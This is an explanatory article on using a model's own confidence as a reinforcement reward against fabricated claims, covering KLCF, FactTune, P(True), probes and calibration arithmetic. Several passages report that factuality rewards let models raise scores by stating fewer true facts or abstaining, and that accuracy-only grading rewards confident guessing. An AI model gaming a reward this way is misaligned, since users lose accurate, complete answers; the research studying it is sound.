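# Using a language model's own confidence as a training reward against fabricated claims

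## Why models state things they do not know, and what a confidence reward is meant to change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). The finished models sometimes state invented details as fact, an error researchers usually call hallucination. One remedy is to have a judge score, during post-training, how likely each statement in an answer is to be true, using only knowledge the model already has. The developers then use the scores as a reward. The best-documented system of this kind is KLCF, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Baidu, describe in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*.

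### Knowledge, its boundary and fabrication

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested language models on facts about Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist with a modest public profile. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but the real birthday is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles and years (2002, 2005 and 2007), all of them wrong.

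A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday or dissertation title wrong. For Kalai, their parametric knowledge probably includes his profession but not his birthday. The *knowledge boundary* lies between those two facts, separating what the model can reliably state from what it would have to guess. The three birthdays are *fabrications*, which are specific false claims that the model states as fact without reliable knowledge of them. Some false claims are not fabrications. If the training text repeats a popular misconception often enough, a model may repeat it with perfect consistency, and a judge built from the same knowledge will probably accept it.

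Nobody can directly observe the boundary between what a model knows and what it doesn't, but three different answers to the same question about a birthday strongly suggest that the model doesn't know the date. Li and colleagues use this kind of evidence. They sample the base model several times on each question and keep the claims that an outside source confirms. They use the base model because they hold that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. What a model knows also depends heavily on how often the subject appears in the training text. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, and the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern fits the Kalai example.

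### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace fabrication to both stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of its text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict another person's. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't reliably tell them apart will also produce invalid ones. For arbitrary facts, this gives a rough lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound relies on an estimate by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to approximate the total probability of items not seen at all.

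The floor applies to models that fit their training text well. It does not make fabrication inevitable, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. Post-training could in principle push a model in that direction, but it often fails to, for reasons given in the second half of the argument.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while *abstention*, which means declining to answer or leaving a claim out, earns zero. Under this grading, abstaining is never the better choice, however unsure the model is. Even a blind guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models, identical except that one always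 indicates when it is unsure and the other guesses instead. The one that guesses scores higher. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The paper proposes that models keep guessing because developers tune them towards such scores, but it does not test this by training models. It recommends announcing a penalty for wrong answers, so that guessing improves the expected score only above a stated level of confidence.

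Guessing is still common among the strongest models of late 2026, though some guess far more than others. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, is designed to measure both how well models recall facts and how well they recognize what they don't know. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were false.

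Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, so knowing a lot and recognizing the limits of that knowledge are evidently separate abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

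The rate should be read alongside accuracy, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Of the two Gemini models, Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or roughly 5% of all questions. Argon answered 48% correctly and gave wrong answers to roughly 2% of all questions. Carbon thus gave ten more correct answers per hundred questions and two or three more false ones, which many users would accept.

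### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Grading a biography means checking dozens of statements, rather than the single answer to a short question, and true and false statements often share a sentence. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split the text into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked each claim separately.

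A model might write, "Adam Kalai is a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI in 2025 and co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. He finished his doctorate in 2002 and was born on 3 July." This answer contains five atomic claims. The profession, employer and authorship are right, but the doctorate year and birthday are wrong.

*Precision* is the share of stated claims that the evidence supports, here 3 out of 5, or 0.6. *Recall* is the share of the wanted facts that the answer states, and it is harder to pin down because nobody can list everything a good biography should contain. Li and colleagues follow a convention that sidesteps the list. They fix a number K of supported claims that would satisfy a reader, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, with a ceiling of 1. *F1@K* is the harmonic mean of the two:

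F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. With K set to 6 for this small case (Li and colleagues use 32 or 64 for real answers), cutting the answer in different ways has these effects:

| Version of the answer | True claims | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
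| Both false claims removed | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Both false claims and one true claim removed | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Only the profession left | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The last three versions have the same precision but different F1@6 scores. An edit that removes two fabrications and one true claim gives a slightly lower F1@6 than no edit at all. That result depends on K. For a reader who wanted only three facts (K = 3), the same edit would raise F1 from 0.75 to 0.80. How much true content a developer should give up to remove a falsehood depends partly on the reader, and the choice of K implicitly sets that tradeoff.

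A claim can also be true without being "supported". Min and colleagues judge support against a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia, so a correct claim about a minor figure can count against an answer if the relevant page omits it.

### Learning from several attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the weights so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. The score is the *reward* and the model in training is the *policy*. KLCF uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, first appeared in DeepSeekMath, work by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward *R*. GRPO then computes each answer's *advantage*:

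advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. The best answer has an advantage of about 1.6 and the worst about −1.1. The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, while limits on the size of each step keep the policy from changing too much at once. Older methods estimate the baseline with a separate critic model, typically as large as the policy. GRPO does not need a critic, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

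GRPO compares each answer only with the others sampled for the same question. If all the answers contain the same invented birthday and earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. At least one answer has to omit the birthday, or get it right, before training can favour doing so. GRPO also gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces a fabrication in an otherwise excellent answer along with the rest. Training can separate the two only over many questions.

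### A judge in place of a search engine

The obvious way to reward factual writing is to extract an answer's claims, search for evidence on each, and score the answer by the share that is supported. This requires many searches. In timings by Li and colleagues, scoring one answer by the FActScore method took about 52 searches and 10.6 seconds, even with the checks running in parallel. They trained on 64 questions at a time with eight answers each, so each update of the weights would have needed more than 26,000 searches to score 512 answers. Their own reward took 2.0 seconds per answer and required no searches.

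Li and colleagues use a *confidence judge*, a model that scores each claim from 0 to 1 using only the knowledge stored in its parameters. The average score over an answer's claims is the *truthfulness reward*. The method still relies on outside checking, but does it beforehand, when the judge is trained on claims checked against Wikipedia. The same checks are used to prepare a *checklist* for each question, a list of verified facts that the base model itself produced. A claim that matches nothing on the checklist is a *flagged claim*. It may be true, but nobody has verified it, and the judge's score is the only evidence about it during training.

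The approach assumes that a model's weights hold usable information about which claims are reliable, and some evidence supports this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for GPT-4 in which the pretrained model was well *calibrated* on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. They add that later training can make a model less well calibrated, which is another reason to anchor the judge to the base model. A judge also needs *discrimination*, the ability to score true claims above false ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. A judge that gave every claim 0.6 would be calibrated if 60% of the claims were true, but its scores would not help separate the true claims from the false ones.

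The reward is meant to make the policy state more claims that fall within its knowledge and fewer that fall outside it. It does not teach the model new facts, nor do Li and colleagues intend it to.

Avoiding false claims is much easier for a model than avoiding them while still giving a full answer. Min and colleagues warned from the start that a model could raise its FActScore by abstaining often or writing fewer facts, because the measure ignores recall. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with FActScore as the factual reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.47 while recall fell from 0.66 to 0.53. On another test, LongFact, recall rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63.

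The judge in that experiment could consult Wikipedia, so rewarding precision encourages a model to say less even when the judge is well informed. When the model scores its own claims, there is a further problem. It may give a true claim about an obscure person a low score simply because the fact appeared only once or twice in its training data, and dropping that claim raises the average score just as dropping an invented birthday does.

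## Choosing a measure of how sure the model is of a claim

A confidence judge has to score each claim, such as DeepSeek-V3's false claim that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, using what the model's weights hold about it. There are several ways to compute the score, and they go wrong on different claims. Training will tend to stop the model from making any true claim that gets a low score.

### Four measures of one claim

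One option is to ask the model whether the claim is true and measure the probability it assigns to answering "true". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called this probability P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt gives the question (when was Adam Kalai born?), a proposed answer (3 July) and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The model does not have to write a reply, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of one). If it assigns 0.35 to "(A)", P(True) is 0.35. This takes one short pass through the model per claim, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which some closed models do not provide.

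Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay near an uninformative 0.5. Adding twenty examples from the same test helped, mainly by bringing the scores closer to the actual frequency of correct answers and less by separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least on short questions. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judge. A stronger model's mistakes are apparently harder to detect, which is a problem when the judge must evaluate a policy that keeps improving.

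Another option is to ask the model the underlying question repeatedly and score the claim by the fraction of answers that match it. DeepSeek-V3's three attempts gave three dates, so "3 July" would score 1/3, and probably less after twenty attempts. This *sampling agreement* works on any model that answers questions, but it takes a lot of compute. Scoring a long answer with 20 claims, at 20 samples per claim, requires 400 short answers. KLCF scores 512 long answers per weight update, so it would need about 200,000 short answers for each update if it used this method.

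Agreement between sampled answers misses errors that the model repeats. Popular misconceptions are one example, and *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes another. A model gets a person's profession wrong near the start of a biography, then invents details consistent with that profession. Several sampled biographies agree because they all make the same mistake. When asked only about the profession in a fresh session, the same model gives inconsistent answers. *IUQ* therefore has the model turn each claim into up to three separate questions and answer them without seeing the biography. For 485 long answers by GPT-4o, this produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 short answers.

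The simplest measure is a *stated confidence*, obtained by asking the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100, that, for example, Kalai was born on 3 July. This takes only a few words of output and no special access to the model. But the reply is also generated text, so a model that invents a birthday can just as easily invent "90%". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried stated scores on several scales for factual questions and dropped them because they performed poorly. They report that such scores have mainly worked on reasoning tasks.

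The model also computes a probability for each token as it writes, so getting the *token probability* of a claim takes almost no extra computation. But this probability reflects doubt about the wording as well as doubt about the fact. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them.

### What a reward needs from the scores

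Researchers usually report discrimination as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here are two invented judges scoring the five claims in a short biography of Kalai:

| Claim | True? | Judge A | Judge B |
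|---|---|---|---|
| Is a computer scientist | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Worked at OpenAI in 2025 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Finished the doctorate in 2002 | No | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Was born on 3 July | No | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average over all five | | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Average without the two false claims | | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated on this answer, but its AUROC is 0.5. Judge B is badly calibrated, with an average of 0.27, but its AUROC is 1. Only Judge B can train the model to drop the fabrications, because removing both raises its average to 0.35, while Judge A's reward stays the same.

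A reward needs good discrimination before it needs good calibration. GRPO computes advantages relative to the group, so doubling all of Judge B's scores, or adding 0.2 to each, would not change the advantages. Calibration becomes important when developers set a cutoff or add the truthfulness reward to other rewards. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, Judge B would reject the whole biography. Developers can often repair calibration afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model's probabilities looked poorly calibrated, but that the same adjustment largely fixed them on all the tests they tried. Rescaling cannot, however, separate a true claim from a false one if both have the same score.

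A good AUROC can be misleading when it compares claims about different subjects. Suppose a judge scores ten claims about Einstein, nine of them true, and ten about Kalai, three of them true. It gives every Einstein claim 0.9 and every Kalai claim 0.3. The judge is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC over all twenty claims is 0.81. But its scores are useless for GRPO, which compares answers only with other answers to the same question. Every biography of Kalai would earn 0.3, with or without the invented birthday. The reward has to distinguish true from false claims about the same subject, which is harder.

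### Why a model might judge better than it writes

A model can detect some of its own fabrications, partly because checking a proposed answer is a different task from producing one. It may write the wrong birthday even when its weights contain the right one. Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 and found that these were right far more often than the model's answers in general. The gap was wider for larger models, which suggests that checking improves faster than writing as models grow.

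Gekhman and colleagues give a more rigorous definition of knowledge, one that does not depend on what the model writes. For a given question, they pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge, relative to a given scoring method, is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is *hidden* if a score based on the model's internal activity ranks more of these pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

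The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and another language model graded them against the known answer. The internal score came from a *probe*, a linear classifier applied to the model's hidden state after the model has processed a question and a proposed answer. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions with labelled answers.

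One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored the candidate answers as follows:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
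| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would write "BMW" about three times in four. P(True) does better but does not distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe ranks both correct answers highest, but it is poorly calibrated, giving "Volvo" only 0.080.

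Across all the questions, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score in every setting. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Sampling agreement would give those facts low scores. If the policy did write "Volvo Buses", repeated sampling would mostly return "BMW" and the true claim would score near zero, while a judge that checks the claim directly might keep it. This favours P(True) over agreement, and it suggests that training a judge on labelled claims could recover more than prompting does. But training reinforces only what the policy writes, so a fact that never appears in the sampled answers earns no reward, even if the judge would have scored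 it highly. Gekhman and colleagues saw a similar limit without any training. Picking the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, has found signals that could support such judgments. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) labelled basketball players, films, cities and songs as known if Gemma 2 recalled at least two of their attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate components, and found some components that were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones.

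These components affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined to say where LeBron James was born. When they strengthened the "known" component, it gave a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The researchers had found both components in the base model, and both still worked in the chat model. That fits Li and colleagues' decision to treat the base model as where knowledge is stored.

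The signal is about the entity, but a reward has to score individual claims. A model may recognize Kalai's name and know the profession but not the birthday. A judge that relied on recognition alone would score all claims about Kalai the same, like the judge that gives each of them 0.3. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for components that predict whether a particular answer will be wrong. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but leaves many errors undetected. Asking the model directly was less informative, because Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even for unknown ones.

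### Ranking claims inside one long answer

Most of this evidence comes from short questions with one answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it carries over to long outputs. Each task in the paper's benchmark, SALT, has exactly one correct long output, which a program can compute. The tasks include multiplying matrices, translating DNA letters, predicting what a piece of code returns and collecting all the words of one category from a passage. The researchers can therefore mark every unit of the output right or wrong without a human or model grader. They scored more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, by single unit (one matrix entry) and by line (one row).

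Confidence was much better at ranking lines than at ranking single units. When the comparison covered only units within the same output, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. This within-output figure is the study's closest match to what a claim-level reward requires.

Among the other findings, scores computed from token probabilities beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. The recalibration method that improved calibration most made ranking worse, so a developer who tunes a judge for calibration alone may make it a worse source of reward. Reasoning before answering, whether prompted or trained in, raised accuracy considerably but lowered AUROC by a relative 23%. A policy that reasons more may therefore make fewer errors, but its confidence may be a weaker guide to which claims are wrong.

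These results may not apply to factual claims. A wrong matrix entry is a slip in a calculation, while an invented birthday comes from missing knowledge, and there is no strong reason to expect both errors to affect the model's confidence in the same way. SALT also focuses on token probabilities and stated confidence, so it offers little evidence about sampling agreement or a trained judge.

Fan and colleagues provide a comparison on factual claims, using biographies and the LongFact questions. These are their average AUROCs:

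| Measure | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Agreement adjusted by separate questions on each claim | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Token probabilities do badly here, as in SALT, but agreement does much better. But I would not take 0.83 as an estimate of how well a reward would discriminate.

The biographies cover 50 people, and part of the score may come from distinguishing well-known people from obscure ones. That doesn't help when every answer in a group is about the same person. GPT-4o produced the correctness labels by checking Wikipedia, so they contain some errors.

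### FactTune-MC: training on sampling agreement

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, were early to train a model for long factual answers on a measure of this kind. Their method, FactTune-MC (for "model confidence"), uses sampling agreement. They applied it to small Llama models from Meta, on short biographies and on questions about common medical conditions. It works as follows:

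1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, ten per person for the biographies.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into atomic claims and turns each claim into a question. The wording has to be precise. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw "basketball" as well as "cello", and the score would drop because of the question, so the method asks "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. The base model Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times.
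4. A program groups the answers that share the same words, ignoring words such as "the". The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's confidence. If 14 of 20 answers give 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year and 6 give 1953, the confidence is 0.7.
5. The average over all claims is the answer's score. For every two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer.

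Ten biographies per person form 45 pairs, so the 288 people in the training set yield up to 12,960 pairs. The researchers then train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the compute-heavy sampling happens only once, before training. At about 20 claims per biography, that sampling still requires roughly a million short answers.

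Step 4 measures the model's confidence on the question, without checking whether the claim matches the most common answer. A biography that gives the birth year as 1953 also scores 0.7, because the score is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 1955. The method thus rewards a model for choosing topics on which its answers are consistent, and assumes that it will then write its most common answer. A variant, FactTune-EC, uses the expected confidence, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which also doesn't depend on the year in the claim. Grouping the answers also adds noise. In the preprint of the paper, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that simple word matching produced better training pairs than asking GPT-3.5 which answers meant the same.

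For comparison, the researchers trained a second version, FactTune-FS, on the same kind of pairs, but scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The starting point for both was a model trained only to imitate the sampled answers. The table gives the average number of correct and false facts per answer in the published version:

| Model and task | Training | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct |
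|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | Imitation only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0.70 |
| | FactTune-FS | 14.5 | 3.7 | 0.81 |
| | FactTune-MC | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| Llama-1, medical | Imitation only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.60 |
| | FactTune-FS | 12.6 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| | FactTune-MC | 11.5 | 5.6 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2, biographies | Imitation only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0.69 |
| | FactTune-FS | 19.3 | 2.8 | 0.88 |
| | FactTune-MC | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
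| Llama-2, medical | Imitation only | 10.7 | 6.2 | 0.63 |
| | FactTune-FS | 13.3 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| | FactTune-MC | 12.9 | 5.3 | 0.71 |

FactTune-MC produced a slightly higher share of correct facts in Llama-1's biographies than FactTune-FS, the version that consulted Wikipedia. But it cut correct facts by 28% as well as false ones by 63%, whereas FactTune-FS cut false facts by 43% and added one correct fact per biography. Shortening the biographies at random to the same length as FactTune-MC's would have removed about 39% of both kinds. The confidence scores therefore helped identify false facts, but not accurately enough to avoid losing true ones.

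A likely reason is that agreement measures how readily the base model recalls a fact. If Llama-1 gives the right birthplace in 8 of 20 attempts, with the other answers scattered, the claim scores 0.4 and lowers the average of any biography that includes it. Checked against Wikipedia, the same claim would count as correct. In the medical answers, by contrast, FactTune-MC increased correct facts while reducing false ones. Facts about common conditions probably appear in the training text far more often than the details of one person's life.

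The comparison somewhat favours FactTune-FS, because the researchers graded every model with the same kind of Wikipedia check they had used to train FactTune-FS. FactTune-MC was also at a disadvantage on Llama-2, because its confidence samples still came from Llama-1, so facts that only Llama-2 had learned could score badly.

The gains were smaller when the researchers started from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. On biographies, FactTune-MC reduced false facts from 6.3 to 5.0 and correct facts from 21.4 to 19.1. On medical questions, it added three correct facts per answer, but false facts rose from 6.7 to 7.2.

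## Training the confidence judge

P(True) requires much less computation than FactTune-MC's sampling agreement, and developers can improve it by training a judge on labelled claims. Li and colleagues train such a judge for KLCF before reinforcement learning begins. This preparation, which also produces the checklists, took about 20 hours on four H100 chips.

### From sampled answers to labelled claims

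Li and colleagues draw the questions from three sets. They use 7,993 questions from ELI5, a public collection of questions that call for long explanations. The other two sets are LongFact-Gen, which has 4,348 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote using the method behind the LongFact test, and LongWiki-Gen, which has 2,248 questions based on Wikipedia articles.

Suppose one question is "Who is Adam Kalai?" The base model gets ten worked examples, then writes eight answers at a high temperature, which makes them more varied. The varied answers include facts that the model states only some of the time, along with many of its errors.

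A claim extractor splits the answers into atomic claims. It is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples that the 72-billion-parameter version produced. It is instructed to extract every verifiable claim, true or not. Each claim must be a complete sentence with no unclear pronouns, because the judge will see it without the question or the rest of the answer. For example, the judge could not score "Was born on 3 July", so the extractor has to write "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July".

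For each claim, a search through a local Wikipedia index returns the ten most relevant documents. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads them and assigns one of three labels. SUPPORT means the documents state or imply the claim, REFUTE means they contradict it, and NOT ENOUGH INFO covers everything else. If Wikipedia gave Kalai's employer but no birthday, the claim about OpenAI would get SUPPORT and the invented birthday would get NOT ENOUGH INFO. The birthday could get REFUTE only if a document gave the real date.

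These are the labels for the claims of the 14B base model:

| Question set | SUPPORT | REFUTE | NOT ENOUGH INFO | Refuted share of settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 319,512 | 9,220 | 44,304 | 2.8% |
| LongFact-Gen | 168,417 | 7,757 | 36,744 | 4.4% |
| LongWiki-Gen | 63,920 | 9,415 | 33,760 | 12.8% |
| All three | 551,849 | 26,392 | 114,808 | 4.6% |

"Settled" here means supported or refuted. The 7B model produced 41,020 refuted claims and the 32B model 24,137, so a stronger base model produces fewer false claims to learn from.

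The labels contain errors, because a search can miss the right document and a language model can misread it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five other factuality-training methods and compared them on a common benchmark. Changing the evidence source or the grading model changed the scores more than any of the methods did. KLCF's judge learns from similar labels, and the 72B model that produces them also grades the finished policy on most of the tests. If that model systematically misreads some type of claim, the judge can learn the mistake and the evaluation can then reward it.

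Li and colleagues discard the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims and rebalance the rest. They triple the refuted claims and randomly drop supported ones until there are two supported claims for every refuted one. For the 14B model, this would give about 79,000 refuted claims and 158,000 supported ones. Without rebalancing, a judge could reach about 95% accuracy by calling every claim true.

They then fine-tune the pretrained model of the same size as the policy to answer "True" or "False" to each claim. Its P(True) is the claim's score.

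### How accurate the judge becomes

Li and colleagues tested each judge on 3,000 separate claims, half of them true and half false. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

| Model size | Untuned | Untuned, with examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.724 | 0.781 | 0.819 |
| 14B | 0.645 | 0.810 | 0.835 |
| 32B | 0.778 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

Most of the improvement comes from showing the model a few examples. For the 14B model, this raises accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 claims adds another 2.5 points, or about 75 more correct verdicts out of 3,000. The untuned model apparently contains much of the relevant information but uses it poorly without examples of the task.

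The 32B judge is no more accurate than the 14B judge, but each has its own test set, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger judge has no advantage. If the test claims came from each base model's own answers, as the training claims did, the 32B judge was tested on a stronger model's mistakes, which Kadavath and colleagues found harder to detect.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.842 for the 14B judge. If true claims are the positive class, this score and the accuracy together imply that the judge accepts about 88% of true claims and rejects about 79% of false ones. It would then be slightly biased towards answering "True", as expected after training on two true claims for every false one.

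The test mixes many subjects, so some of the 83.5% may come from identifying the subjects on which the model is usually accurate. Li and colleagues do not report an AUROC for claims within a single answer.

One of their baselines uses an untuned P(True) score as the reward for training the 14B policy. On LongFact, the policy's recall fell from 0.61 to 0.23, while precision rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. With the trained judge as the only factual reward, recall was 0.63 and precision 0.79. On LongWiki, however, the trained judge gave higher precision than untuned P(True) (0.72 against 0.57) but lower recall (0.37 against 0.50), so a more accurate judge does not necessarily preserve true claims.

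### Few false claims, many false alarms

One reason is that false claims are much rarer in actual answers than in the test. Suppose the 14B judge is 83.5% accurate on true and false claims alike, and that it scores 1,000 settled claims from each of two question sets:

| Per 1,000 settled claims | ELI5 | LongWiki-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 28 | 128 |
| True claims | 972 | 872 |
| False claims that the judge calls false | 23 | 107 |
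| True claims that the judge calls false | 160 | 144 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are right | 13% | 43% |

On a balanced test, 83.5% of the claims this judge calls false would be false, but on ELI5 only about one in eight is. Dropping every claim it calls false would remove about seven true claims for each false one on ELI5, and 1.3 for each false one on LongWiki-Gen.

Suppose the judge has accuracy *a* on both true and false claims, and a share *t* of the base model's claims are true. The judge correctly rejects a share *a*(1 − *t*) of all claims and wrongly rejects (1 − *a*)*t*. These are equal when *a* = *t*, so for at least half of its "false" verdicts to be right, the judge's accuracy must be at least *t*, which is 97.2% on ELI5 and 87.2% on LongWiki-Gen. To do more good than harm, the judge must be more accurate on topics where more of the base model's claims are already true.

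Assuming equal accuracy somewhat underestimates the judge. With the 88% and 79% implied by the F1 score, the shares of correct "false" verdicts rise to about 16% and 49%. Many of the unsettled claims are probably false, which could also raise the shares. If half of them were false and the judge were 83.5% accurate on them too, the shares would be 32% and 62%. But the judge wasn't trained on such claims, so 83.5% is optimistic.

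Rebalancing also distorts the scores. True claims outnumber false ones by 2 to 1 in the training data, but by about 35 to 1 among the base model's settled ELI5 claims. If the judge were perfectly calibrated on the training data, a claim it scored 0.5 would have even odds of being true there. Among the ELI5 claims, the odds would be 35/2 times higher, so the claim would be true about 95% of the time. On LongWiki-Gen, the figure would be 77%. Correcting the scores for this difference leaves the order of the claims unchanged, but the correction is not linear, so it can change which of two answers has the higher average score.

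The judge is still useful, because the reward varies with the score instead of deleting claims below a cutoff. A true claim scored 0.45 lowers the reward less than an obvious fabrication scored 0.05. But a score below 0.5 is weak evidence that a claim is false, particularly on everyday subjects.

### How far the judge assesses itself

Li and colleagues call their judge a self-assessment module that relies on the model's internal knowledge. But the judge's training labels come from Wikipedia, so it learns what is true as well as what the base model knows.

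KLCF's labels can differ from the base model's confidence in both directions. If the model repeats a popular misconception in all eight answers, the labels train the judge to give that claim a low score. If the model guesses a date and gets it right in one answer out of eight, the correct date becomes a positive example because Wikipedia supports it, even though the model had no reliable knowledge of the date.

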